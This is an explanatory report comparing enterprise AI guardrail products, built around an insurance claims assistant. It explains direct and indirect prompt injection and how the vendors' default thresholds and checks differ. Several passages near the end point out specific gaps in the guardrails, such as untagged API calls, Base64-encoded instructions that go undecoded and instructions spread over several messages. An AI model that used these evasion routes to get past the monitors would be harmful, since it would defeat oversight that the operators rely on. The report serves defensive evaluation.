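# Ready-made AI guardrails for enterprises: ease of adoption and configurability

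## What an AI guardrail is and what can be configured

An AI guardrail is a check outside a language model. It inspects the model's inputs, its outputs, or the actions it is about to take with software tools, and can allow, flag, edit or block each one. Companies put guardrails around chat assistants and, increasingly, agents, which are language models that look things up, change records and take other actions on someone's behalf. Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft, Google and Cisco sell guardrails.

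A ready-made guardrail, which vendors also call plug-and-play or out-of-the-box, is sold to work as delivered, with the vendor's harm categories and settings. Each setting has a default value that applies unless the customer changes it. Sendín (2026), in *Inside AI Guardrails*, compared four such products for the AI company ML6 and illustrated the risks with an insurance assistant that retrieves records and acts on them. This example covers most of what a guardrail has to handle.

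### One claim, from message to reply

Suppose an insurer uses an AI assistant to handle claims. A policyholder writes that a burst pipe ruined the kitchen floor, attaches a repair firm's invoice as a PDF and asks to be reimbursed. The assistant reads the invoice, looks up the policy in the customer's records, drafts a payment and replies.

Some risks are attacks on the model itself. A direct prompt attack is a user's message written to make the model ignore its instructions or safety training. An indirect prompt injection consists of instructions hidden in a document, web page or tool result that the model reads while doing its task. Microsoft calls these "user prompt attacks" and "document attacks". The attacker is the user in the first case and a third party in the second. The policyholder with the wet kitchen may be honest and still upload an invoice that someone else has tampered with.

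A guardrail inspects content at an intervention point. Microsoft Foundry, a platform for building agents, has four: user input, tool call, tool response and output. At user input, a classifier reads the policyholder's message, and if it detects a direct prompt attack, the message does not reach the model. The invoice passes through the same point if the application sends it with the message, but it arrives later as a tool response if the assistant fetches it from storage. Microsoft's document check can run at either point, so the insurer has to know which route its documents take.

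Next, before the assistant looks up the record, the guardrail can inspect the tool call, meaning the choice of tool and the data sent to it. The guardrail can then scan the whole returned record for hidden instructions before any of it enters the assistant's memory. If the scan finds any, Microsoft's guardrail stops the assistant immediately.

The drafted payment is also a tool call, and it involves money. What a guardrail catches here depends on which risks the customer has configured it to detect. Microsoft's worked example for this point is a check for hateful content, which would not detect a payment to the wrong account. *AgentTrust* (2026) makes a similar criticism of Llama Guard, a widely used open classifier. It argues that Llama Guard classifies a disk-erasing command based on the surrounding text, without accounting for the action being irreversible, and it proposes a checker for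 agents' actions as a remedy. Some existing products do check the action itself. In Copilot Studio, another Microsoft tool for building agents, Microsoft (2026) runs a security check on each action and allows or blocks it before the tool runs.

The last check is on the reply, before the policyholder sees it. *Persona Guardrail* (2026), which sets out a defence framework for agents, points out that this check can stop a bad response even after an attack has influenced the agent. The check can't undo the payment draft, which already exists by then.

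Microsoft says each intervention point adds a delay of about 50 to 100 milliseconds. The insurance claim is checked at six points if the payment tool sends back a confirmation, so the policyholder would wait roughly 0.3 to 0.6 seconds longer.

Other products divide the work differently. Google Cloud's *Model Armor overview* describes screening prompts and responses. On AWS, developers can write code to check tool inputs and results, and AWS publishes a sample. Foundry's tool checks are still in preview and work with only eight kinds of tool. If the insurer's payment system connects some other way, the checks have no effect on it, even if the settings page shows them as on.

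### From score to action

The detector is the part of a guardrail that does the judging. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey of guardrails against direct prompt attacks, sorts detectors by how they work: fixed rules and patterns, statistical classifiers, or a second language model that judges the text. Products now mix these methods. The policy engine beneath Foundry's guardrails combines all three, according to Microsoft's November 2026 post *Your Agents Are Running. But Are They Safe and Compliant?*

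A classifier reads text and returns a score or a level. A threshold determines whether the score counts as a finding, and a finding triggers an action. AWS sells the classification step separately. The service described in AWS's *Use the InvokeGuardrailChecks API in your application* only returns a number between 0 and 1 for each check and leaves the customer's software to act. If the policyholder's message scores 0.62 for prompt attack, it counts as a finding at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.8.

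Vendors' levels can measure different things. For hate, violence and similar content, Microsoft's levels measure the severity of the content, while Google's measure the detector's confidence that the content belongs in the category. Google's "High" setting should therefore flag a mild but unmistakable insult, because confidence is high, while Microsoft's "High" should let it pass, because severity is low. With both vendors, the "Low" setting flags the most. Microsoft's table labels "Low" as least restrictive and "High" as most restrictive, but the same rows describe the opposite behaviour, so a buyer should go by the described behaviour.

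A guardrail can detect a problem without blocking it. In detect-only mode, it records what it would have blocked and lets it pass. Google calls this "inspect only" and Microsoft calls it "annotate", although Microsoft's table of actions offers "annotate" for models and only "annotate and block" for agents. Microsoft's attack detector returns separate "detected" and "filtered" values, so an attack that was found but let through is marked true for the first and false for the second. Google's service returns a verdict, and the customer's application that called it has to do the blocking.

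### Measuring hits and false alarms

Four numbers describe how well a detector does at a given threshold. Suppose the claims assistant receives 100 requests, 10 of them harmful, and the guardrail sorts them like this (the figures are invented):

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Harmless | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 17 | 83 | 100 |

- Recall is the share of harmful items that the guardrail catches: 8 of 10, or 80%.
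- The false positive rate is the share of harmless items that it wrongly flags: 9 of 90, or 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that are in fact harmful: 8 of 17, or about 47%.
- The base rate is the share of all traffic that is harmful before any filtering: 10 of 100, or 10%.

A guardrail might flag harmless content, such as swearing by someone filing a claim after an accident (Sendín).

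Recall and the false positive rate usually move together. A lower threshold catches more attacks and also stops more honest policyholders. The base rate belongs to the traffic, and no setting changes it, but precision depends on it heavily:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If only 1% of requests are harmful, which is probably closer to what an insurer receives, the same detector is less precise. Of 1,000 requests, it flags 8 of the 10 harmful ones and 99 of the 990 harmless ones. Although the detector itself is no worse, its precision falls to about 7%, meaning that more than nine in ten alarms are false.

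### Safety training and access permissions

A model's developer normally trains it to refuse harmful requests. A guardrail is a separate check that does not change the model. Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the guardrail allows the prompt or reply it inspects and the model still produces harmful content, so either one can stop an attack. *AgentTrust* argues for using both because an external check needs no retraining and catches mistakes that a trained model still makes. The guardrail adds less protection if it and the model tend to fail on the same inputs, and a message disguised well enough to get past one may well get past the other.

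An access permission is a fixed rule about who may open a record or use a tool. If the assistant's account can open only the logged-in policyholder's file, no wording in a message or an invoice will open someone else's. A guardrail's classifier, by contrast, makes an estimate from text and is sometimes wrong. *AgentGuardian* (2026), a paper on access control for agents, also distinguishes Llama Guard's verdicts, which it classes as model judgements with thresholds, from access rules written by people. Sendín warns that ready-made guardrails are no substitute for defining permissions.

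### What the customer can set

Products differ in what they expose, but the settings fall under nine headings.

| Setting | What the customer decides | For the claims assistant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk categories | Which harms the detectors look for | Prompt attacks and personal data come first; honest accident reports may describe violence |
| Thresholds | The score or level at which a finding leads to action | Stricter for hidden instructions than for rude language |
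| Intervention points | Where each check runs | Tool calls as well as messages, because payments pass there |
| Action | Record, mask or block, and what message the user sees | Mask bank details in a reply; block a suspect payment |
| Language | Which languages the detectors must handle | Every language policyholders write in |
| Custom topics and word lists | Subjects and phrases outside the vendor's categories | Legal advice; competitors' names |
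| Written policies | Rules in ordinary language | No discussion of another person's claim |
| Exceptions | Which sources, tools or parts of a prompt skip a check | The insurer's own policy wording |
| Logging | What the system records, and who can read it | Claims contain medical and bank details |

Some guardrail settings take real preparation. AWS's *Detect and filter harmful content by using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* lists six predefined content categories with adjustable strength. The customer can add denied topics, exact-match words and patterns for sensitive data, such as the format of a policy number. A word list can hold up to 10,000 entries of at most three words each, according to AWS's *Prerequisites for using Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*. For a denied topic, the customer writes a short, precise definition and picks sample phrases. AWS advises against phrasing the definition as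 an instruction or in the negative.

Language is easy to overlook. The Dutch word "hoe" means "how" and begins many questions, but Sendín notes that it may set off an English moderation filter.

Developers can reduce false alarms by exempting some text from the guardrail's checks. Microsoft suggests exempting trusted sources when document scanning flags too much, and AWS lets developers mark the part of a prompt that the guardrail should check, leaving out search results or earlier conversation. However, the guardrail will not check any text that an attacker manages to put into an exempted source.

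Logging is sometimes necessary, but it can also retain sensitive content. Google's inspect-only mode is useful only if the customer has also turned on Google's logging service. With AWS, blocked content can appear as plain text in the logs, and AWS tells customers who don't want that to disable those logs. For example, if an insurer blocks a message because it contains a medical history, that history may still be stored in the insurer's logs.

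Settings also interact. In Foundry, an agent without its own guardrail inherits its model's, but a guardrail assigned to the agent replaces the model's entirely. If a developer gives the claims assistant a guardrail that only checks payments, the assistant therefore loses every other check it inherited. Google offers some protection against this kind of mistake by letting an organisation set a floor, a minimum that all its projects must meet.

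### From always-on to rules the customer writes

Guardrails also differ in how much setup they need from the customer. Those that need the least run by default, and a few cannot be turned off. Google applies its filter for child sexual abuse material to everything, and customers cannot disable it. Microsoft assigns a default guardrail to every model, and only customers it has approved may turn the content filters off.

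A preset is a named bundle of settings, such as "strict" or "public-facing", that the customer chooses in a single decision. Guided questions require a little more input. In a preview feature of Foundry, Microsoft asks who will use the agent, where its inputs come from, whether it handles sensitive data and whether it can take consequential actions, and then proposes controls to match. The insurer could answer these questions in a few minutes without knowing what a threshold is.

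More configurable guardrails let the customer supply the rules. Most guardrail models check for risks defined in advance, according to *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026), though some have recently added ways for customers to define their own. Written-policy guardrails are the most configurable of those that use only ordinary language, because they apply rules that the customer supplies when the check is run. Other products turn such rules into stricter controls. With the gateway described in AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026), customers write policies in natural language or code, and AWS enforces them outside the agent's code, where the agent's behaviour can't affect them.

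The newest product at this end is AWS Greenlight, which AWS released in preview on 1 December 2026. Customers set rules for what their agents may do, and the service uses mathematical logic to prove that the agents will stay within them (Wheatley, 2026, *AWS greenlights autonomous AI agents to take control*). It also looks for gaps and conflicts between rules, including combinations of access that are dangerous only together (Millward, 2026, *AWS Greenlight Gives Partners A Go At AI Agent Governance*). For the insurer, one such combination might be permission to edit a policyholder's bank details and to draft payments. The proof covers only the rules as written, so the insurer still has to write the right ones. AWS seems to expect that to be hard. Its chief executive, Matt Garman, told an audience of consultants and resellers that customers "need your help" to put these tools in place.

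## Why vendors offer guardrails that need no security configuration

A vendor could deliver a guardrail switched off and leave every setting to the customer. The argument for delivering it switched on, with the settings already chosen, has five premises:

1. Many companies that deploy AI have nobody on staff who knows how to secure it.
2. Most customers keep the settings a product arrives with.
3. Customers who write their own settings often get them wrong.
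4. Attacks change faster than a customer can update its rules.
5. A control that nobody turns on protects nobody.

If all five hold, the vendor should choose the settings, because the vendor has the specialists. All five are plausible, but only the one about mistakes in hand-written settings has solid measurements behind it, and those come from firewalls.

### Missing staff and untouched defaults

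In October 2023, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published *Shifting the Balance of Cybersecurity Risk* with the NSA, the FBI and agencies from twelve other countries. The guidance describes IT staff as "frequently overloaded" and short of time to understand security settings. It gives no figures for this and refers to IT departments in general. AI security is a newer speciality, so people who know it are probably even scarcer, but this is an inference.

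How much expertise a customer needs depends on what it wants to change. Most insurers could not build their own detector. *OneShield* (DeLuca, Zhang et al., 2025) describes how IBM built one for messages about self-harm. The team trained a first classifier on Reddit posts and ran it over IBM's own language-model logs, which held more than 156 million records. People then marked which of its hits were correct before the team trained the final version. Changing a threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 takes seconds, but finding out whether 0.8 is better for a particular insurer requires a sample of that insurer's traffic with the attacks already marked. A company with no security staff is unlikely to have one.

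In the textbook *Principles of Computer System Design*, Saltzer and Kaashoek (2009) advise designers to make defaults safe because most users won't change them. They give no measurements to support this claim about users. It may also be less true of companies than of individual consumers, since a large company may employ a team to configure settings.

### What firewalls show about hand-written settings

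A firewall decides which traffic may pass between a company's network and the internet. In *A Quantitative Study of Firewall Configuration Errors*, Wool (2004) examined 37 sets of firewall rules from 2000 and 2001, all for Check Point's FireWall-1. Wool checked each set for 12 errors, such as letting any kind of traffic in from outside. Nine of the 12 errors appeared in more than half of the firewalls. Every firewall had at least one error, and all but one had more.

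The study also contains the best available evidence on defaults, because Check Point had changed some of them. In version 4.0 and earlier, three options that were on by default let address lookups and network diagnostic messages pass from anywhere to anywhere. Version 4.1 had those options off by default and included a setup wizard that wrote two protective rules. An administrator who accepted the new defaults and ran the wizard would avoid five of the 12 errors.

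The average fell from 9.63 errors to 7.17, about half the drop Wool had hoped for. Wool thinks the most likely explanation is that the improvements reached only new installations and newly written policies, while administrators who upgraded an existing firewall kept their old, insecure settings. If that's right, the old defaults stayed in use after the product version that introduced them had been replaced, which fits the maxim about users not changing things. The evidence is still weak, because the percentages in the study imply only eight firewalls on the older versions, and companies that install new versions promptly may be more careful in other ways.

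In a larger follow-up, *Trends in Firewall Configuration Errors*, Wool (2010) examined 84 rule sets from two vendors, Check Point and Cisco, and counted 36 errors. This time, every error was one that administrators make in rules they write themselves. Newer software versions had no fewer of them. Wool concludes that the earlier improvement came from better defaults, and that a new version does not help people write better rules. For guardrails, this suggests that a vendor can fix the settings it chooses, but better defaults won't improve whatever the insurer has to write for itself.

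Complicated rule sets had more errors. For a Check Point firewall, Wool measured complexity by multiplying the number of rules by the number of network connections on the firewall, then adding the number of named machines and groups that the rules can refer to. The number of errors then follows roughly this line:

errors ≈ 8 × log₁₀(complexity) − 10

A firewall with the median value for each measure has 79 rules, 4 connections and 572 named objects. Its complexity is 79 × 4 + 572 = 888, for which the formula predicts about 14 of the 36 errors. Every tenfold rise in complexity adds about eight more. Part of this increase occurs because a longer list of rules is more likely to contain at least one bad rule of each kind. Wool advises keeping each firewall simple and putting a new part of the network behind its own small firewall instead of adding rules to the main one.

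These figures may overstate the problem. The rule sets came from organisations that were willing to pay for an audit or for auditing software, and probably already suspected trouble. Wool also co-founded AlgoSec, which sells such software. The data is more than twenty years old.

Wool could count firewall errors because auditors broadly agree on what they are. For instance, nobody should manage a firewall over an unencrypted connection. There is no comparable agreement on the right guardrail threshold for prompt attacks, and a value that suits a bank's public chatbot may be wrong for the claims assistant. As with firewalls, though, more complex guardrail configurations probably have more errors. An insurer with three denied topics should find it easier to keep them right than one with sixty, plus a dozen exempted sources and a separate threshold for each tool. Written-policy guardrails replace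 some of those settings with ordinary language, but they also make errors.

### Changing attacks and unused controls

Sendín argues that attack techniques evolve rapidly, so a company that builds its own guardrail may find it difficult and expensive to maintain. Sendín does not measure this, and has worked with Cisco, one of the vendors. However, DeLuca and colleagues, who argue for more customisation, also acknowledge that NeMo Guardrails, a toolkit in which developers write rules for a conversation, needs ongoing updates because it relies on rules fixed in advance.

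If someone tries a new attack on one customer, the vendor can in principle retrain its detector and protect all the others. That is a reason to let the vendor maintain the detector. It doesn't do much to justify letting the vendor pick the threshold, the action or the intervention points, because the insurer could choose all of those and still receive the updated detector.

Customers also still have maintenance to do when the vendor supplies updates. Wool's findings on upgraded firewalls suggest that improved defaults may not reach a customer whose settings date from an older version, and Sendín tells companies not to treat guardrails as a "set-and-forget configuration".

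Some companies, such as an insurer with a launch date, might go without a guardrail if it took a week to set up, though how many would do so is an open question. Microsoft avoids this problem by assigning default guardrails to its models, so customers get some protection without having to decide anything.

Even when switched on, a guardrail that inspects only chat messages does little for an insurer whose main danger is in uploaded invoices. It may also do harm if the insurer concludes that it has dealt with prompt attacks and stops looking for them.

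### Secure by default

Security engineers worked out much of this reasoning long before language models existed. Two design principles from 1975 are relevant.

Under the principle of psychological acceptability, a protection mechanism should be easy enough to use that people routinely apply it correctly. It should also match how they already think about what they want to protect, because people make mistakes when they must translate their goals into a very different language. An insurer thinks in terms like "no payment to a new bank account until a person has checked it", which is hard to translate into a setting for a prompt-attack score between 0 and 1. By this principle, the insurer's errors would be partly the designer's fault. Vendors use presets and guided questions to try to do the translating for the customer.

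The other principle is fail-safe defaults, which originally meant that a system refuses access unless a rule grants it. This makes a designer's mistakes easier to notice. A legitimate user who is wrongly refused will complain, and someone will fix the permission, whereas ordinary use may never reveal that the designer forgot to forbid something.

Saltzer and Kaashoek's 2009 version keeps the name but gives a different reason, that users leave defaults alone. A guardrail that searches for harmful content lets through everything it doesn't recognise as harmful, so however strict its default threshold, it has the weakness that the original 1975 principle was meant to prevent. Vendors can satisfy the 2009 version by choosing sensible settings, but to satisfy the 1975 version, the insurer needs access permissions that let the assistant draft only payments that a rule allows.

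CISA's guidance calls on manufacturers, explicitly including makers of AI systems, to apply these ideas. It defines a product as "secure by default" if it resists the most common attacks as delivered, at no extra charge. CISA compares this to seatbelts, which come with every new car, and says the complexity of security configuration "should not be a customer problem".

The same passage also requires manufacturers to let customers configure the controls further, again at no extra cost, so it does not endorse guardrails with nothing to configure. The product should also make customers "acutely aware" that they are taking on risk when they move away from a safe default. Inside Privacy's *CISA Publishes International Guidance on Implementing Security by Design* covers the first version, from April 2023, which asked manufacturers to write "loosening guides". Unlike a traditional hardening guide,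 which lists the steps that make a product safe, a loosening guide starts from a safe product and explains the risk of each change that makes it less safe. A guardrail vendor could do the same by stating, beside each threshold, what kinds of attack a more lenient value tends to let through.

The guidance is voluntary, and CISA has relied on persuasion to spread it. Companies can sign a pledge to make a good-faith effort towards seven security goals. More than 200 software manufacturers had signed by May 2025, according to CISA's *Secure by Design* page. Bright Defense's *CISA Pledge Adds Vendor Review Signal* reports that the count has since reached 367. Bright Defense, which sells compliance services, sensibly advises buyers to ask for evidence about the product and not to rely on the pledge alone. The insurer cannot judge from a signature whether a guardrail's default threshold suits its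 claims.

CISA is in a weaker position now than when it wrote the guidance. In October 2026, it was still recovering from major workforce cuts (Geller, 2026, *CISA promises proactive defense in new strategic plan*). Lauren Zabierek and Bob Lord, who led its Secure by Design work, have left and started their own software safety organisation (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA's former Secure by Design chiefs launch their own software safety organization*).

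Other bodies are still developing the secure-by-design principle. In July, the Center for Internet Security (CIS, 2026) and the industry group SAFECode updated a guide to it and expanded the coverage of AI. But buyers shouldn't assume that a regulator has checked any guardrail's defaults against the principle.

### What vendors gain

Vendors also have commercial reasons to make guardrails easy to adopt. The reasons below are inferred from vendors' position in the market, and no study cited here measures them.

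Trials are short, and if an insurer gives each of three products two weeks, one that takes ten days to configure is at a disadvantage even if it would be the best of the three after a year. Customers can also get any setting wrong and then call the vendor for help. One detector with one set of defaults can serve a bank, a hospital and an insurer, which spreads the cost of training it over all of them, whereas tailoring it would require skilled labour for each customer.

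A trial reveals false alarms more readily than missed attacks, and the incentive this gives vendors should worry a buyer most. In the earlier example with 1,000 requests, 10 of them harmful, the guardrail wrongly flagged 99 honest requests and missed 2 attacks. The insurer will hear about many of the 99, because policyholders whose claims are blocked tend to phone. It will learn of the 2 missed attacks only if something visibly goes wrong and someone traces it to the assistant.

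Real attacks may be much rarer than that. Suppose one request in 10,000 is an attack and the trial covers 5,000 requests. The chance that the trial includes no attacks is then 0.9999^5,000, or about 61%. Without any attacks in the trial, the insurer couldn't tell a guardrail that catches every attack from one that catches none, and would choose between them on false alarms, speed and price.

This gives vendors a reason to choose lenient defaults. A vendor that raises its threshold for blocking gets fewer complaints during the trial, and the extra missed attacks probably won't show up until later, if ever. The original argument for fail-safe defaults also relies on the observation that people notice refusals but not gaps.

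Vendors also have reasons to avoid missing attacks. A publicised breach would hurt a security vendor badly, some buyers run their own attacks during a trial, and published benchmarks count missed attacks. Among the four products that Sendín tested at or near their default settings, the one with the fewest false alarms also missed by far the most attacks, while another caught most attacks but blocked the most legitimate prompts. So a buyer can't tell from incentives alone whether a given product favours catching attacks or avoiding false alarms.

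Not everyone in the market gains from simplicity. Consultants earn money when products need setting up, and AWS assumes that they do in asking its resellers to help customers with Greenlight. Vendors that sell on flexibility, such as IBM, benefit when buyers believe that defaults are inadequate.

### IBM's case for customisation

DeLuca and colleagues, writing for IBM Research, name three gaps in existing guardrails. Many are built into the model they are supposed to check and may share its blind spots. Many behave inconsistently, and many are hard to adapt to a company's needs or to a change in policy. They call one-size-fits-all solutions "unfeasible", which contradicts the idea of one product with the same defaults for everyone.

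OneShield separates detecting content from deciding what to do about it. Several small detectors read a text at the same time, and each reports only what it finds, such as a person's name or hateful language. A component called the policy manager collects the findings and chooses an action, so a rule can depend on a combination of findings. For example, a customer might allow names and mildly offensive language, but block any text that contains both a name and even a trace of hate. The policy manager also has templates for different privacy laws, such as the European Union's and California's, because the laws define personal data differently.

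The design reflects a weakness in fixed defaults. A default can determine whether a text contains medical details, but whether that is a problem depends on who receives the text. The claims assistant should send an injury summary to the injured policyholder, but sending it to the repair firm would be a serious leak. No vendor can set the right rule in advance for all its customers, because the rule depends on each customer's business.

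The paper's results also show that a vendor's accuracy figures can be a poor guide to performance on other data. The self-harm detector had a precision of about 96% on its test data. IBM then ran it on contributions to InstructLab, an open-source project for improving language models. Precision fell to 37.5% on the background passages in those contributions, even though the detector caught every passage about self-harm and its false positive rate dropped from 2% to 0.24%. The likely explanation is a low base rate, since those figures imply that only about one passage in 700 concerned self-harm.

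IBM dealt with this by having a bot mark suspicious contributions and hold them back from automatic acceptance until someone on a team of about ten had reviewed them. This makes sense for a volunteer project, but an insurer that used the same detector to block every flagged message automatically would turn away mostly innocent people.

This evidence doesn't show that customers do better when they customise. DeLuca and colleagues don't compare tailored settings with defaults, and they are promoting their own product. The two deployments they describe are IBM's internal AI platform and a project run by IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat. Neither resembles a company with no AI security staff. OneShield also supplies its privacy rules as templates, which are a kind of ready-made setting.

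The complaint about existing products is also dated, because vendors have added guided questions and rules in plain language since the paper appeared in July 2025. IBM's stronger argument is that some decisions depend on facts only the customer has, which remains true however simple the settings page becomes. But customers may still get those decisions wrong, as they did with the firewalls Wool studied.

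### A secure default can still need configuring

A product can be "secure by default" without being "no configuration", and the reverse, though people often treat the two as the same and CISA's description of products that need "little to no configuration changes" encourages this. Check Point's version 4.0 let address lookups through as installed, with no work by the administrator, and this was one of the errors on Wool's list. Version 4.1 shipped with that option off, which was safer, but an administrator whose network needed the lookups then had to write a narrow rule for them.

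The claims assistant presents the same choice. It is safest to start with the assistant drafting no payments until someone at the insurer has decided which accounts it may pay, up to what amount, and when a person must approve. But the assistant would then be disappointing to demonstrate on the first day. A guardrail that needs no setup would let it draft payments immediately and rely on a classifier to flag anything suspicious.

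Strict content settings raise a milder version of the problem. A violence threshold that suits a children's homework helper could block honest accident reports. The insurer would then have to loosen it for claims, and should know what protection it loses by doing so. Microsoft tells customers to test whether its default filters work for their own application.

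## Checking what the default settings cover

The protection an insurer gets on the first day depends on the guardrail's default settings. Vendors publish most of these, so someone at the insurer can audit them before buying anything. The work is mostly reading, but vendors often describe a filter on one page and the conditions for using it on another. It helps to go in a fixed order:

1. List everything the model reads and does. The claims assistant reads the policyholder's message, the invoice and the customer record, and it drafts payments and replies.
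2. For each item, find out which checks run if nobody changes anything. A list of features does not settle this, because a product may include a detector that is off by default.
3. Look for conditions. A check may work only with certain languages, document lengths or ways of calling the model.
4. Record each value with the date of the page. Where the vendor gives no value, count the risk as uncovered until someone has looked in the product itself.

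An audit like this establishes which checks run. Finding out how often they catch an attack takes testing.

### Three products compared

Microsoft Foundry, Amazon Bedrock Guardrails and Google Model Armor all have detailed public documentation. Amazon Bedrock is AWS's service for running language models. The table gives the date of the documentation each value comes from.

| Setting | Microsoft Foundry | Amazon Bedrock Guardrails | Google Model Armor |
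| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful content | Hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm on (June 2026) | Customer chooses (August 2026) | Child sexual abuse material always on; customer chooses the rest (October 2026) |
| Threshold | Medium severity (June 2026) | No default on the filter page (August 2026) | No default in the template instructions (August 2026) |
| Direct prompt attacks | On (June 2026) | Customer turns the filter on; some calls need tags (June 2026) | Customer turns the filter on (August 2026) |
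| Instructions hidden in documents | Not on the default list (June 2026) | Definitions mention only user prompts (June 2026) | Same filter reads text in documents (October 2026) |
| Intervention points | User input and output; tool checks optional and in preview (June 2026) | Prompts and responses (August 2026) | Prompts and responses (October 2026) |
| Languages | Eight, for harmful content (June 2026) | Three in the Classic tier (November 2026); up to 60 in Standard (June 2025) | Multi-language detection optional (August 2026) |
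| Length limit | None on the filter pages (June 2026) | None on the filter page (August 2026) | 65,536 tokens for most filters (November 2026) |

Only Microsoft's column describes a full set of defaults. Microsoft assigns a default guardrail to its Azure OpenAI models, except the speech model Whisper. This guardrail blocks the four kinds of harmful content at medium severity or above in both prompts and replies. It also checks prompts for direct prompt attacks, and replies for protected material such as song lyrics or code copied from public repositories. Microsoft says customers can't edit this guardrail but can create their own and use that instead.

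Medium severity should suit the insurer fairly well. Microsoft rates personal accounts of violence as low severity if they show no violent intent, so most accident reports should pass. An angry message from a policyholder, such as "I hate you! You are so stupid", should also pass, because Microsoft lists it as an example of low-severity hate. The filter is more likely to block photographs that the insurer needs. Microsoft rates pictures of wounds and damaged objects as safe, but death scenes and autopsies as medium and graphic injuries as high, so the default would probably block some of the evidence in a claim for a fatal accident.

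AWS and Google supply ready-made detectors and leave the customer to choose the settings. On Bedrock, the customer creates a guardrail and picks a strength for each filter. Google Cloud's *Create and manage templates* describes a similar step, in which the customer creates a template, a named set of filters and confidence levels. Many developers will probably start from the vendor's sample code, whose settings then act as the default.

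In the March 2026 version of Google Cloud's *Create and manage templates*, the main sample flagged possible prompt attacks at any level of confidence. By August, Google Cloud had changed it to flag only high-confidence findings. Two companies that copied the sample five months apart would therefore have ended up with the most and least sensitive settings.

The filters in the sample code also vary by programming language. In August, the Python sample set up the prompt-attack filter at medium confidence and no filters for hate or harassment. The Java sample set up filters for hate, harassment, sexual and dangerous content, but not the one for prompt attacks. These choices aren't errors, since a sample only has to show how the code works, but a developer in a hurry could easily mistake them for recommendations.

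Google's written advice also varies. The August instructions recommend High for prompt attacks, to limit false positives. In October, Google Cloud suggested starting at Medium, or at High for applications like Gemini Enterprise, Google's workplace assistant. It also said the most sensitive level might suit prompt attacks where a miss would be very damaging. The claims assistant can draft payments, so the insurer has a better reason than most to try that level and count the false positives.

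### "High" blocks the most on one scale and the least on the other two

AWS, Microsoft and Google all use the words Low, Medium and High. *Configure content filters for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* explains that AWS uses them for the strength of the filter, so a higher setting blocks more. Microsoft uses them for severity and Google for confidence, so a higher setting blocks less with both.

| Setting | Microsoft blocks | AWS blocks | Google flags |
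| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Low, medium and high severity | Only high confidence | Low, medium and high confidence |
| Medium | Medium and high severity | Medium and high confidence | Medium and high confidence |
| High | Only high severity | Low, medium and high confidence | Only high confidence |

If a detector rates a policyholder's message as hateful with moderate confidence, AWS's filter blocks the message at High and allows it at Low, while Google's allows it at High and flags it at Low. An insurer that moves from Google to AWS and keeps every filter at High would therefore go from the most lenient setting to the strictest, and policyholders would probably complain within days. Moving from AWS to Google would make the filters lenient without prompting any complaints.

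Microsoft adds to the confusion by reversing its labels and calling Low the least restrictive setting. The same mistake also appears on its page about severity levels and affects its practical advice. Microsoft tells customers to start restrictive and then relax, but says to begin "with higher severity thresholds". An insurer that followed this literally would start by blocking only the most severe content. *Configure content filters*, an older Microsoft document from December 2025, correctly describes blocking at low, medium and high severity as the strictest configuration.

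One message is enough to check whether Low or High is the stricter setting. Foundry should block the "You are so stupid" example with the hate filter at Low and allow it with the filter at High. Recording settings as behaviour, such as "blocks medium severity and above", also helps, because a colleague who reads only "Medium" or "High" has to remember which product's scale it is.

### Prompt attacks in messages and documents

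Microsoft's default settings include the check for direct prompt attacks. It is less clear whether they include the check for document attacks, which are the insurer's bigger worry. In December 2025, *Configure content filters* described prompt shields, Microsoft's name for the two checks together, as on by default, but a table below that text marked the document check "Off". The table is more specific and is probably right.

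Microsoft's June 2026 list of defaults does not include document attacks. Microsoft's sample policy for a custom filter, from the same month, adds the document check explicitly. This is weaker evidence that the check is off by default, since the sample also spells out settings that are on anyway. In November, Microsoft brought its safety features for agents together under the name Foundry Safety, and the defaults may have changed. The quickest way to find out is to start creating a guardrail, because Microsoft displays the default controls next to the form. Until then, the insurer should assume that the document check is off.

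Microsoft says the document check recognises several kinds of attack, including fraud and commands to steal data or falsify information. So the default list omits the check most relevant to a tampered invoice.

If the application puts the invoice's text into the prompt, Microsoft requires the developer to enclose that text in a pair of markers that identify it as a document, in addition to turning the check on. The developer should also convert special characters into codes so that the safety system can read the text correctly. Without the markers, an invoice pasted into the policyholder's message would presumably get only the checks for user messages, which look for a different kind of attack.

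Microsoft has another defence against document attacks, called spotlighting. It rewrites the document in base-64, a code that represents data using letters, digits and a few symbols, so that the model trusts the contents less than its instructions. The encoding makes a document about a third longer, which raises the cost of processing it. The model also sometimes mentions the encoding in its reply, which would confuse a policyholder.

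Microsoft leaves spotlighting off by default and offers it only through the Chat Completions API. In June 2026, spotlighting did not work for agents. Microsoft warns that adding an unsupported control to an agent's guardrail has no effect. Yet Microsoft also says the guided set-up enables spotlighting for agents that call external tools. The insurer could follow that recommendation and see spotlighting in its settings, but get no protection from it.

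On Bedrock, even direct attacks can get past a filter that is turned on, because an attack can look much like a developer's instructions. AWS's *Detect prompt attacks with Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* gives an example in which the developer tells the model that it is a banking assistant, and the attacker then tells it that it is a chemistry expert. A filter that read the whole prompt might flag the developer's instructions.

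AWS has developers put tags around the user's input so that the filter checks only the text inside them. This applies to InvokeModel, a call that sends a prompt to a model, and to a variant that returns the reply piece by piece. Without tags, these calls do not filter prompt attacks, so an insurer that reads only the settings page could see the filter set to High and not know that it is checking nothing.

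If the developer tags only the policyholder's message, the filter skips the invoice. Tagging the invoice too would make the filter check it. But AWS defines all the attacks this filter looks for as user prompts, so the insurer shouldn't assume it will detect instructions that a third party has hidden in an invoice.

Google uses one filter for messages and documents. According to Google Cloud, it covers PDFs, plain text, CSV files and the common Microsoft Office formats. Once the customer turns it on, it has the broadest document coverage of the three. It does not decode text written in Base64 or similar codes, so an attacker could hide an instruction in encoded text, which a capable model can often read without help. Microsoft lists encoded text among the attacks its detectors look for.

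Google also inspects each prompt and response separately, without considering the earlier conversation. In Chat Completions, Microsoft checks the latest user message. An attacker can therefore try to spread an instruction over several messages that are each harmless when read alone.

### Languages and data location

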